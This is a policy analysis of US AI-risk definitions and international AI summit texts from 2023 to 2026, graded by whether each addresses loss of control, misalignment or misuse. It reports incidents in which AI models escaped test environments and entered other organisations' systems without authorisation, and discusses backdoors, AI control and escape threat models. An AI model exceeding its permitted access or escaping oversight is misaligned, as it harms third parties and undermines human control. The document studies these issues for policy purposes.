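Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The revocation is a single line in a long list of Biden orders in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The line is section 2(ggg), according to the US Code notes in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. In the opening section, Trump complained about diversity programmes and border policy but did not discuss AI, so the rescission order is no evidence that he objected to the clause on evading human control, which was revoked with the rest of Executive Order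 14110. On 17 March he formally reported the revocation to the Speaker of the House in the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025).

The revocation also removed the basis for the reports Biden had required from companies, including the results of any tests for self-replication. NIST's voluntary guidance, which did not depend on the order in the same way, stayed available.

Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). The order does not define risk. The only term it defines is "artificial intelligence", using the definition in an existing statute. Trump made it US policy to sustain and enhance American dominance in AI, and told his advisers to write an action plan within 180 days. He described one possible defect in AI systems, "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". People would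 have put such an agenda there on purpose, whereas misalignment is unintended.

Trump also ordered a review of everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and told them to suspend, revise or rescind only the actions that stood in the way of the new policy. An agency could therefore have kept working on evasion of oversight if it could show that the work helped American companies, though no one had told it to. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* slightly overstates the order's scope by describing it as an instruction to end all of Biden's measures regulating advanced models.

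### From AISI to CAISI

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation on 3 June 2025. The center would be industry's main point of contact in the government for testing, make voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security. According to the Commerce Department, as quoted in MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*, these evaluations would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

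The department also wanted CAISI to look for backdoors and "other covert, malicious behavior" in AI systems made by adversaries. A backdoor is a hidden instruction that makes a model misbehave when it meets a particular trigger. This is the item on the list closest to loss of control, because the model would be secretly working against its users. But the malicious intent would be the foreign developer's, so the remit scores (c). CAISI's staff could use many of the same techniques to find concealed behaviour that no developer had intended, in American or foreign models, but the department did not ask them to.

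Observers disagreed about how much had changed. A MeriTalk headline described the Commerce Department as ditching safety. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Carson's view was more accurate on misuse. AISI's guidance had dealt only with misuse, and its taskforce on national security testing, TRAINS, continued after the renaming. TRAINS began with experts from six departments and agencies and included more than ten by May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

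The 2025 list covers cyber, biological and chemical risks but omits model autonomy, which Biden had asked AISI to test in October 2024. Because the words "such as" introduce the list, CAISI could still have tested for autonomy if it could call the risk demonstrable.

### Control as a research aim in the AI Action Plan

The administration published its action plan, *Winning the Race*, on 23 July 2025 (reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*). The plan discusses the dangers of frontier models and research on controlling AI in separate passages that don't refer to each other.

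The passage on frontier models concerns national security. The White House warned that the most powerful systems might soon bring new risks in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, as well as new security vulnerabilities. It put CAISI in charge of evaluating these risks with developers and agencies that had the relevant expertise. It also argued for testing American models because the United States was ahead, so the risks in its models were probably a preview of what its adversaries would soon have. This is a sound argument for measuring what a model can do in hostile hands, but not for measuring propensity, which the White House did not ask CAISI to do.

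The plan's research passage calls for breakthroughs in interpretability, robustness and control. Interpretability is the attempt to explain a model's output from its internal workings. Robustness is the ability to keep working properly under attack or in unfamiliar conditions. The plan does not define control. Among safety researchers, "AI control" usually means methods that would keep a system from doing serious damage even if it were misaligned, such as having a second, trusted model check its actions. An engineer might read the word more loosely as anything that makes a system do what its operator wants.

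The White House's reasoning suggests that it meant "control" in the looser sense. It wrote that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, that this makes models hard to predict, and that unpredictability is a problem for defence and other work where lives are at stake. Its remedy was a programme led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. In this account, the military needed control before it could rely on AI. The White House did not mention models that might resist their operators, and unpredictability alone is not a mismatch with human intentions, so the passage falls just short of (b). The plan as a whole scores (c).

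Control therefore remained a research aim after it had disappeared as a category of risk. The difference may hardly matter to scientists, because a method for detecting deception works equally well whatever the government's reason for funding it. It matters more for policy. A finding that a model can help make a chemical weapon would go to an agency with a mandate to act on it, but the plan created no test, threshold or reporting duty for models found to deceive their supervisors.

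Elsewhere in the plan, the White House told the Commerce Department to revise NIST's risk management framework by removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. It did not ask the department to add or remove anything on control. The Biden-era profile that accompanies the framework already omitted loss of control.

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, an order against state AI laws. In it he called the revoked Biden order "my predecessor's attempt to paralyze this industry". He named no danger from AI systems but told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court. The task force could challenge laws such as California's Senate Bill 53, which requires frontier developers to report loss of control incidents.

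### A definition built on cyberattacks

Models that could find software flaws very quickly prompted the White House to act in 2026. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) identified the first as Mythos, which Anthropic withheld from the public, and reported that an administration committed to staying out of the industry's way was preparing to become a gatekeeper. On 5 May the government announced that it would evaluate new models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before their release. Officials said they had renegotiated Biden-era agreements (The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026)). NIST already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major models before and after release.

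On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It created the first presidential category of potentially dangerous models since the revocation more than sixteen months earlier.

| | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Executive Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Category | Dual-use foundation model | Covered frontier model |
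| Dangerous capabilities | Weapons, cyberattacks, evasion of human control | "Advanced cyber capabilities" |
| How a model enters the category | It meets a published definition | The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified benchmark |
| What developers do | Report training plans and test results, by law | Give the government access for up to 30 days, if they choose |

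Trump kept one of the three capabilities in Biden's definition. A hypothetical payments model that hid transfers from a bank's auditors would fall outside the new category, however well it deceived people.

The overlap with loss of control is larger than the wording suggests. A model that finds and exploits vulnerabilities without help has one of the main skills needed to break out of a sealed test environment. The NSA's benchmark will therefore identify some of the models most capable of escaping, even though officials designed it to find those most useful to attackers. It measures capability, but not how likely a model is to try to escape.

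The section on crime also assumes a human culprit. Trump told the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting "anyone who utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer", including people who use AI agents to do so. The order scores (c).

Three days after signing it, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, on the use of AI by the armed forces and intelligence agencies. As quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the memorandum requires the systems they adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". This turns the Action Plan's idea into a condition for government use. The phrase is closer to loss of control than the appeals to human oversight in many AI texts, because it concerns a property of the system. But it does not suggest that a system might evade its operators, so on its own it stays at (d).

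The research service read the June order as part of a shift from AI safety, by which it meant work such as aligning models with human values, to AI security, meaning protection against threats such as cyberattacks. It was right about the definitions but overstated the change in what agencies did, since most of the practical guidance under Biden had also been about misuse. The service also warned that a voluntary scheme could fail if a major developer declined to take part, officials drew the criteria too narrowly, or 30 days was too short. The administration had also used compulsion. It required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, which shows that it was willing to act firmly on a risk it recognised.

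The White House finished the voluntary framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the White House had discussed the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. A Semafor columnist sympathised with critics who pointed out that nobody approves medicines by secret methods, but thought the real problem was that the government did not yet have much of a method. Outsiders cannot tell whether officials test for anything beyond the cyber capabilities that the order mentions.

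### The incidents of 2026 and the White House accord

By then, companies were disclosing a kind of failure that the June order had not covered. In early August, Meta said that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had breached another company's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. According to Nolan, a contractor's mistake in setting up the test gave the model internet access, and the model then found and exploited a vulnerability. Anthropic and OpenAI had reported similar incidents. By September, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation.

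These incidents had all three elements of loss of control described in the *International AI Safety Report*, at least in a weak form. The models had the necessary skill, and the faulty set-up gave them the opportunity. Propensity is harder to judge, since a model told to attack a practice target may not recognise that it has left the exercise. The reports of the incidents do not describe systems that people could no longer stop. But no malicious user was involved, so a policy aimed at criminals and foreign adversaries did little to address such incidents.

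On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord calls for four layers of supervision:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment;
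- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board, which receives the others' reports and sees that the company fixes problems.

The first layer covers cyber, biological and chemical risks, repeating CAISI's 2025 list. It also asks companies to ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. That clause covers unintended intrusion by the model itself, so the accord reaches (a). Its reference to monitoring alignment means it also reaches (b). Among the texts graded here, it is the first from Trump's second presidency to reach either. The Seoul ministers had gone further by also describing deception of supervisors and unauthorised replication.

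The accord is weaker evidence of government policy than its grade suggests. The companies took on all the duties, and the signatories left laws or regulations for later. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described it as Washington formally adopting industry self-regulation in response to a run of safety failures. The people in the room disagreed about what they had signed. Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic said the accord was only "a start".

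Trump did sign a binding order that day, which told agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in official documents and communications (Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). In the safety literature, superintelligence means a system far more capable than people, and it is the usual subject of warnings about human extinction. In official US documents from October 2026 onwards, the term may also refer to ordinary AI, such as a spam filter. On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" that would consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Neither the new name nor the choice of people to consult indicates which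 risks the government recognises.

### The argument over demonstrable risks

The first argument for concentrating on demonstrable risks is that a small testing centre cannot examine every danger someone can imagine. It does most good where its results are reliable and another agency can act on them. The second is that rules against a danger that never materialises still burden companies. Trump argued in June that American leadership in AI came partly from refusing to burden companies with regulation. The approach also has a Biden-era precedent, since NIST excluded "speculative risks" from its 2024 profile.

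The events of 2026 give this case some support. After models had broken into outside systems, the administration had a text about unintended hacking within about two months of Meta's disclosure. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President Vance commended working with AI companies instead of regulating them on the day of the signing. On this view, the government had waited for evidence and responded in proportion to it.

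Critics can reply that the evidence consisted of intrusions into the systems of organisations that had not agreed to take part in any test. Full loss of control would be much harder to put right, so a government that waits to see it demonstrated would learn that the risk was real too late for the knowledge to be useful. The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026), published eight days before the accord, argued that frontier AI was exposing the limits of current testing and of how the United States governs emerging risks.

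The administration also applied its own standard inconsistently. When the Commerce Department put biosecurity on its list, nobody had demonstrated a mass-casualty attack with an AI-assisted pathogen. Researchers could demonstrate only a capability. By the same measure, evasion of oversight was demonstrable too, because models had already done it in laboratory experiments. The strongest objection is that researchers had contrived the conditions of those experiments. That objection carried more weight in June 2025 than after the incidents of 2026, which happened by accident in tests that the companies were running for other purposes.

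The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a critique of the June order, accepts that policy should rest on evidence. But while the administration asks for proof of danger before it acts, the federation wants verifiable grounds for trust before people rely on a system. The paper argues that nobody should accept AI outputs in high-stakes uses purely out of "institutional faith".

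Either approach needs a public body that can produce evidence. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that CAISI, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research (ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026)). Officials had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about its independence, according to PBS News' version of the story, *AP sources* (2026). If the centre's evaluators had found a model evading oversight that autumn, the public probably would not have heard about it from them.

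## The New Delhi Declaration and US statements abroad in 2026

The United States endorsed the New Delhi Declaration in February 2026, a year after refusing to sign the Paris statement. Neither text mentions loss of control. The New Delhi text also omits misalignment and misuse, so it scores (d) on the reading scale, as the Paris statement did. But it drops or softens most of the language that the Trump administration reportedly disliked in the Paris statement.

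### The paragraph on secure and trusted AI

In the section called "Secure and Trusted AI", where a warning about dangerous systems would most naturally belong, governments begin by calling "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" the foundation for trust and for economic and social benefits (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). They add that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". This is as close as they come to acknowledging a danger, and they don't explain what the security aspects are.

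The governments then recognise the importance of security in AI systems, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions, and policy frameworks that allow innovation while promoting the public interest. Security in AI systems usually means protecting them from attackers, such as people who steal a model's weights or plant a backdoor in it. The paragraph gives no hint that security also covers models that deceive their supervisors, though a government worried about such models could read it that way, since some of the same monitoring would catch both problems. The paragraph doesn't fit (c), misuse only, either, because the governments never mention anyone who might do harm.

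The words "safety" and "risk" appear nowhere in the declaration, although the series had begun as the AI Safety Summit.

The rest of the section concerns the Trusted AI Commons, a platform for sharing tools, benchmarks and good practice. Follow-up work on the platform could cover loss of control if, for example, a laboratory contributed a test for deception or self-replication. However, governments only "recognize the development" of the platform, which they describe as voluntary and non-binding. The short declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times.

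Governments mention national sovereignty in the preamble, not in the section on security. In the preamble, they promise to work towards "shared understanding, while respecting national sovereignty" of how AI could serve humanity, so the reservation about sovereignty applies even to an exchange of views.

### What had changed since Paris

The press reports linked the Paris refusal to language on multilateral governance, inclusivity and sustainability. The New Delhi text differs on all three.

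| Subject | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What AI should be | "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy" | "secure, trustworthy and robust" |
| Environment | Sustainability, in the title and as a priority | "energy efficient AI systems" |
| International governance | A priority in its own right | "shared understanding, while respecting national sovereignty" |
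| Named risks | Risks to information integrity | None |
| Earlier summits | Praise for Bletchley and Seoul | No mention |

Fortune (2026) summed up the declaration's principles as "inclusive, human-centric AI development", but neither adjective is in the text. The declaration still expresses the aim of inclusion in other words. Much of it is about affordable access to AI for poorer countries, and India framed it with a Sanskrit motto meaning "Welfare for all, Happiness of all". The word "governance" is also missing, although governments twice endorsed international cooperation. The United States therefore seems to have objected in Paris to governance by international bodies, and to vocabulary the administration associated with its domestic opponents, more than to cooperation itself.

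It is unclear whether American negotiators obtained any of these changes. The Council of the European Union circulated a revised draft on 10 February, nine days before the leaders' gathering as dated in the declaration. The draft matches the final text except for small corrections, and the section on secure and trusted AI is identical, so the wording was settled before the delegations arrived. India may never have intended to include safety, or an earlier draft may have contained it. The Trump administration did have time to influence the text, since it had been in office for a year, whereas the French presidency released the Paris statement about three weeks after Trump's inauguration.

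### Who endorsed it

The official list of endorsers has 92 entries: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Press reports give lower totals because countries kept joining. India counted 88 endorsers on 21 February, and Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had brought the total to 91 by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

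The United States endorsed the declaration, as did China, Russia, Ukraine, Israel and Iran. A text that all six could accept is unlikely to have committed any of them to much, so the US endorsement, like the one at Bletchley, is weak evidence of what the government believes.

Britain, the other prominent country that refused to sign in Paris, also signed. It had complained that the Paris text lacked practical clarity on global governance, yet the New Delhi text offers even less on that subject. Its attention to security may have met Britain's other complaint, but the signature still gives some support to those who doubted Britain's explanation for refusing in Paris.

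### Kratsios and global governance

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, led the American delegation. On Friday 20 February he told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He spoke shortly before an expected leaders' statement, according to the AFP report in Daily Tribune, *U.S. 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). The declaration came out the next day, and the United States was among its endorsers.

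The full speech, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), explains that position. He argued that AI governance must serve "the particular needs and interests of particular people", and so must be local. He said international bureaucracies would centralise control and slow adoption, and that developing countries were already falling behind. He wanted each country to build "AI sovereignty" by adopting the best available technology, preferably American, while its own companies developed theirs.

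The argument for local rules is reasonable for many uses of AI, since countries can sensibly differ on how schools or employers may use it. It is weaker for loss of control, because a model that escaped from a company in one country could copy itself to servers in another, whose own rules would not have prevented the escape. Kratsios didn't discuss such a case.

He also objected to concentrating policy on "safety and speculative risks", which he said "inhibits a competitive ecosystem, entrenches incumbents, and isolates developing countries". He didn't say which risks were speculative. Loss of control is an obvious candidate, since NIST had used the same adjective in 2024 to explain what it left out of its list of generative AI risks, but Kratsios could equally have meant mass unemployment or other predictions about the future. The risks he named were "climate or equity", which he called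 ideological obsessions and excuses for bureaucratic management.

Kratsios compared AI with nuclear power, which he thought the world had abandoned for decades out of fear, giving up a more abundant future. The comparison supports his claim that caution can mean losing benefits, but it doesn't show that any particular fear about AI is mistaken.

The danger he described most directly was that measures taken in the name of safety would make people more likely to use AI for "tyrannical control". The phrase refers to governments controlling citizens, which is a concern about misuse. The speech therefore scores (c), as Vance's did in Paris.

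Kratsios said that safeguards were necessary to earn public trust, and listed protecting children, intellectual property, workers and communities, and preventing censorship. He preferred to regulate particular uses and sectors by updating existing law. That approach leaves a gap on loss of control. Banking rules can govern a model that a bank uses, but a model that deceives its developer before release doesn't yet belong to any sector.

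One of Kratsios's announcements came closer to the concerns ministers raised in Seoul, where they called for more data on highly capable agents. He promised an AI Agent Standards Initiative to develop "industry-led, open, and secure" standards, which could eventually cover how people monitor and stop an agent. He presented the standards as a way to give the public confidence in a new technology and did not suggest that agents might evade human control.

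### Why the United States signed

Kratsios did not mention the declaration in his speech, and the US government does not appear to have explained its endorsement publicly. The best explanation is that the text no longer contained what the administration had objected to. It also contained things Kratsios wanted, including respect for sovereignty, voluntary, industry-led measures, and wide adoption of AI.

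The endorsement is slightly awkward because, in the same speech, he advised countries against joining international efforts that were "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". The declaration clearly does not sacrifice any country's self-determination, but a critic could fairly call it symbolic.

The text's non-binding status can't explain the change, since the Paris statement was also non-binding. Commercial interest is a better supplementary explanation. The three other officials named in the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) were under secretaries from the State and Commerce departments and the ambassador, Sergio Gor. Kratsios used the summit to promote the American AI Exports Program, with new financing from several agencies and a "Tech Prosperity Corps" that would send technical volunteers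 abroad under the Peace Corps. He also noted that Trump had repealed a Biden-era export rule that placed India in a second tier of partners. It would have been odd to offer developing countries American AI while refusing to sign India's text about access to it. I infer this motive from the purpose of the visit, as no official has given it as the reason.

Little suggests that the administration signed because it had changed its mind about safety. Two weeks earlier, it had declined to back the main scientific assessment of AI risk.

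### The second International AI Safety Report

The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, published in early February 2026, treats loss of control as one of the risks of general-purpose AI. Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, confirmed that the United States had declined to support it. The first edition, published in January 2025, had named the US Department of Commerce, but it appeared only days after Trump's inauguration, so American support had almost certainly been arranged under Biden.

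The US government gave no public reason for declining to sign the final version. Bengio said that American officials had commented on earlier versions. The Commerce Department did not respond to a reporter's request for comment. Backers of the second edition included Britain, the EU and China.

Backing the report is different from endorsing a summit text, because a government could support the report without agreeing with its findings. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) explains that 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of an expert advisory panel, while the independent experts who wrote the report had full discretion over its content. The refusal is therefore harder to attribute to a disputed passage, although officials may still have worried that readers would take support for agreement.

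The administration may have disliked what the experts wrote. Kratsios's complaint about speculative risks later that month would fit that explanation. But the report also contains strong evidence for dangers that the administration did recognise. It found that AI systems matched or exceeded experts on some tests relevant to biological weapons, and that criminals and state-backed attackers were using AI in cyber operations. If the administration objected only to the material on loss of control, it would have been giving up an international endorsement of its own concerns.

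The other possible explanation for the refusal is a general US retreat from international bodies. The United States had left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement in January. If so, the refusal would not be evidence of the US position on loss of control. Both explanations could be true, and the available evidence doesn't strongly favour either.

Governments had commissioned the report at Bletchley, but they didn't mention it in the New Delhi Declaration. An American objection to the report was therefore no obstacle to signing.

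### The G7 and the United Nations

By 2026, others shared the American scepticism about safety language. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, described a cycle in the G7's statements on AI, from early enthusiasm to safety concerns and then to messages about prosperity. According to the think tank Brookings, G7 leaders invited executives from frontier AI companies to join them at that summer's summit in Évian, France.

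Within weeks of the G7 summit, all 193 UN member states met in Geneva for the first session of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with a first report from a UN scientific panel to inform them. In February, Kratsios had accused the forum of maintaining "a general atmosphere of fear". It had not yet met or agreed a text, so he seems to have objected to the idea of such a forum.

### The talks with China

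The administration was more willing to discuss AI risk in bilateral talks with China. Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, and the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a communication channel for incidents. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists both as the seventh of eight outcomes.

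The White House called the agreement a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and reported that both sides had agreed to use "super intelligence" for AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The term is only Trump's name for AI in general. The Chinese ministry's list, however, uses "AI" throughout.

The channel could be the most useful part. If a model under test at an American company reached the open internet and broke into a bank in Shanghai, the bank would see an intrusion from American addresses, and Chinese officials might suspect an attack by the US government. A quick warning could correct that suspicion and help the bank shut the model out. American companies had already disclosed that their models had entered other organisations' systems during tests, so the scenario is a modest extension of real events.

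However, neither government has publicly said that this is the purpose. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. An AI-assisted attack by criminals could qualify as easily as a failure of control. Without a definition of qualifying incidents, the agreement stays at (d). Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) still thought the summit's steps were important because the working groups it created could keep disputes from escalating.

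*China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that Xi said the technology had to develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. Xi's phrase is closer to the idea of loss of control than anything Trump said, but it is a general principle that could refer to who makes decisions as much as to systems that evade supervision.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) paraphrases Trump as opposing global regulation that could "control or stifle" AI. He acknowledged that the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management, which was a little more than he had conceded before, but he didn't identify the harms. Xi again called for the two countries to keep AI under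 human control.

The results of the meeting are uncertain. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on minimum guardrails and said the leaders had discussed superintelligence without defining it. EconoTimes' summary of the Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the most detailed version the next day, in a CNBC interview that Reuters covered in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Later in the interview he described a narrower promise, that neither side would launch a "major military operation" without human involvement. Under that promise, a commander could order an offensive and let drones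 choose their own targets.

Either promise concerns human control over weapons. It could reduce the harm from a malfunctioning weapon and keeps people able to notice the malfunction, but it doesn't cover a civilian model that escapes from a laboratory. When Bessent spoke of dangerous AI in the same interview, he meant Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks.

These talks qualify the administration's rejection of global governance. At least by Bessent's account, it was prepared to accept international limits on AI when it negotiated them with its main rival and when they covered military use. It did not want a multilateral body to supervise American companies. A bilateral agreement on loss of control would be consistent with that position, though nothing published so far amounts to one.

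### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain brought AI loss of control back to multilateral diplomacy on 30 November 2026, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact". Burnham said people must remain able to direct advanced AI and made this central to Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. The compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026).

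The concern behind it is much closer to Bletchley's than to New Delhi's. Burnham warned that AI development was approaching a point where machines would build their successors with little or no human involvement. The day before, the directors of Britain's AI Security Institute had written to him that there were no known methods for making sure a model consistently behaves as its developers intend. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reported that they also saw "no reliable evidence" that current techniques could ensure the safety of more capable systems. Their first point describes the alignment problem, although Britain had renamed the institute after the Paris summit to emphasise security.

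The US government does not appear to have responded publicly in the first days after Burnham's announcement. Kratsios's speech suggests that Washington would resist a compact among G20 members, particularly one enforced by a new international body. It might object less to the compact's contents, since the White House accord of 29 September already asks American companies for independent outside evaluation and the channel with China already involves communication about incidents. Washington could therefore accept much of what Britain is asking for but refuse to put it in a multilateral text.

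## Whether US diplomacy followed US risk definitions

US definitions of AI risk poorly predict which summit texts the United States endorsed. The table lists each text with the domestic definition in force that week, both graded on the same scale: (a) a failure of control that starts in the system, (b) misalignment, (c) misuse only, or (d) none of these.

| Summit text | Grade | United States | US definition in force that week | Grade |
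|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 1 November 2023 | (b), and (a) on the natural reading | Endorsed | Executive Order 14110, two days old | (a) |
| Seoul Declaration, 21 May 2024 | (d) | Endorsed | Executive Order 14110 | (a) |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 22 May 2024 | (a) and (b) | Endorsed | Executive Order 14110 | (a) |
| Paris statement, 11 February 2025 | (d) | Refused | None: Trump had revoked Order 14110, and Order 14179 names no danger | (d) |
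| New Delhi Declaration, 21 February 2026 | (d) | Endorsed | Commerce Department's tasks for CAISI; AI Action Plan | (c) |

The two grades match exactly only for Paris, the text the United States refused. This match doesn't mean much, because a (d) is given when a document doesn't mention the danger, and two documents can omit it for unrelated reasons. More loosely, the United States endorsed control language only while its own definition of dangerous AI included such language. But neither later text contained any, so this pattern hasn't been tested.

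The US positions at the three summits have four possible explanations. US diplomacy may have followed domestic definitions of risk, or the change of administration may have altered both. The host governments may have changed what the summits were about, or the United States may have objected to wording about multilateralism, inclusion and climate. More than one may be partly true, so the test of each is which US endorsements and refusals it can explain.

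### Definitions at home and positions abroad

If US diplomacy had followed domestic risk definitions, changes at home should have come first. Bletchley looks like the best case, since Biden signed the order with its clause on evading human control two days before the summit opened. But officials had hoped to settle the declaration's wording by 25 October, five days before he signed. The two texts also describe the risk in mostly different terms, with the order referring to deception and the declaration to alignment with human intent. American officials more likely brought the same general view of the risk to both texts than derived one text from the other.

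A clearer case of US policy influencing an international document lies outside the summit series. In *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, an article for Lawfare, Kraus (2025) quotes Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, who said that the G7's 2023 code of conduct for AI developers was "built heavily upon" the promises that companies had made to the White House. Those promises included testing whether models could copy themselves, and the G7 code recommends evaluations for "self-replicating" models, so a control-related item did pass from the US document into the international one.

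The Seoul ministers' statement fits US definitions less well. Both the statement and Biden's order cover the evasion of human control, but the statement also names misalignment, which the order does not mention. The nearest domestic match was a NIST draft from the month before, but NIST removed misalignment from the final version in July, two months after the United States had endorsed the idea in Seoul. The simplest explanation is that the ministers did not have to meet NIST's test of existing evidence.

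Under Trump the order of events reversed. The revocation of Biden's order did come before Paris, by three weeks, but that left a gap, and the administration filled it only after Vance had spoken:

- **February 2025.** In Paris, Vance criticised foreign rules on American technology companies.
- **March 2025.** NIST told partner scientists to drop "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members, and to give priority to reducing ideological bias, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*
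- **June 2025.** The Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute. One of CAISI's new tasks, which Kraus quotes, was to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".
- **July 2025.** The White House published the AI Action Plan. In it the administration complained that too many international efforts had promoted burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct with "cultural agendas".

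The last two entries show domestic policy following the diplomatic position, at least for those months. Objections that Vance had raised in diplomacy in February became part of a testing centre's remit in June and of national strategy in July. The new definitions cannot have caused the Paris refusal, because they did not exist yet.

The US had defined its AI risks by February 2026, but those definitions don't explain the outcome of the New Delhi summit. The administration had listed cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and backdoors in foreign models as dangers. If American negotiators had raised these concerns, the summit declaration would probably show some sign of them. The version published by India's Ministry of External Affairs refers only to "potential security aspects".

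### The change of administration

US risk definitions and summit diplomacy both changed between Seoul and Paris, when the presidency passed from Biden to Trump. Under Biden, the United States endorsed all three texts from the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and its definition of dangerous AI included evasion of human control. Within a month of Trump's inauguration, it had no such definition and had refused to endorse the Paris text.

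Kraus gives the fullest argument for this explanation. Biden's government led or joined several international efforts on AI, including the first major UN General Assembly resolution on the subject, and was among the first to sign the Council of Europe's AI treaty. Trump's government was hostile to foreign technology rules, which it linked to trade, and some Republicans regarded "AI safety" as a euphemism for left-wing social policy. Kraus's evidence for this Republican view is an accusation by Senator Ted Cruz, who does not speak for the executive branch. Some documents on AI safety also cover misinformation, diversity and climate change. Kraus infers that the administration may therefore have come to distrust all talk of AI risk, including loss of control, even where only a small part of it is politically sensitive.

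That is plausible for Paris but less so for the administration's domestic texts, where officials easily separated the risks they cared about, weapons and cyberattacks, from the rest of the safety agenda.

The break was also less complete than the two rows suggest. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) cites April 2025 guidance in which the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to prioritize AI that is "safe, secure, and resilient". It also reports that CAISI was still convening the international network of safety institutes in early 2026. There was also continuity on military AI. Biden reached an agreement with Xi Jinping on limiting AI in nuclear decisions, and Trump later reached one with Xi on human involvement in military decisions. The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott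 Bessent counted the later agreement among the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia.

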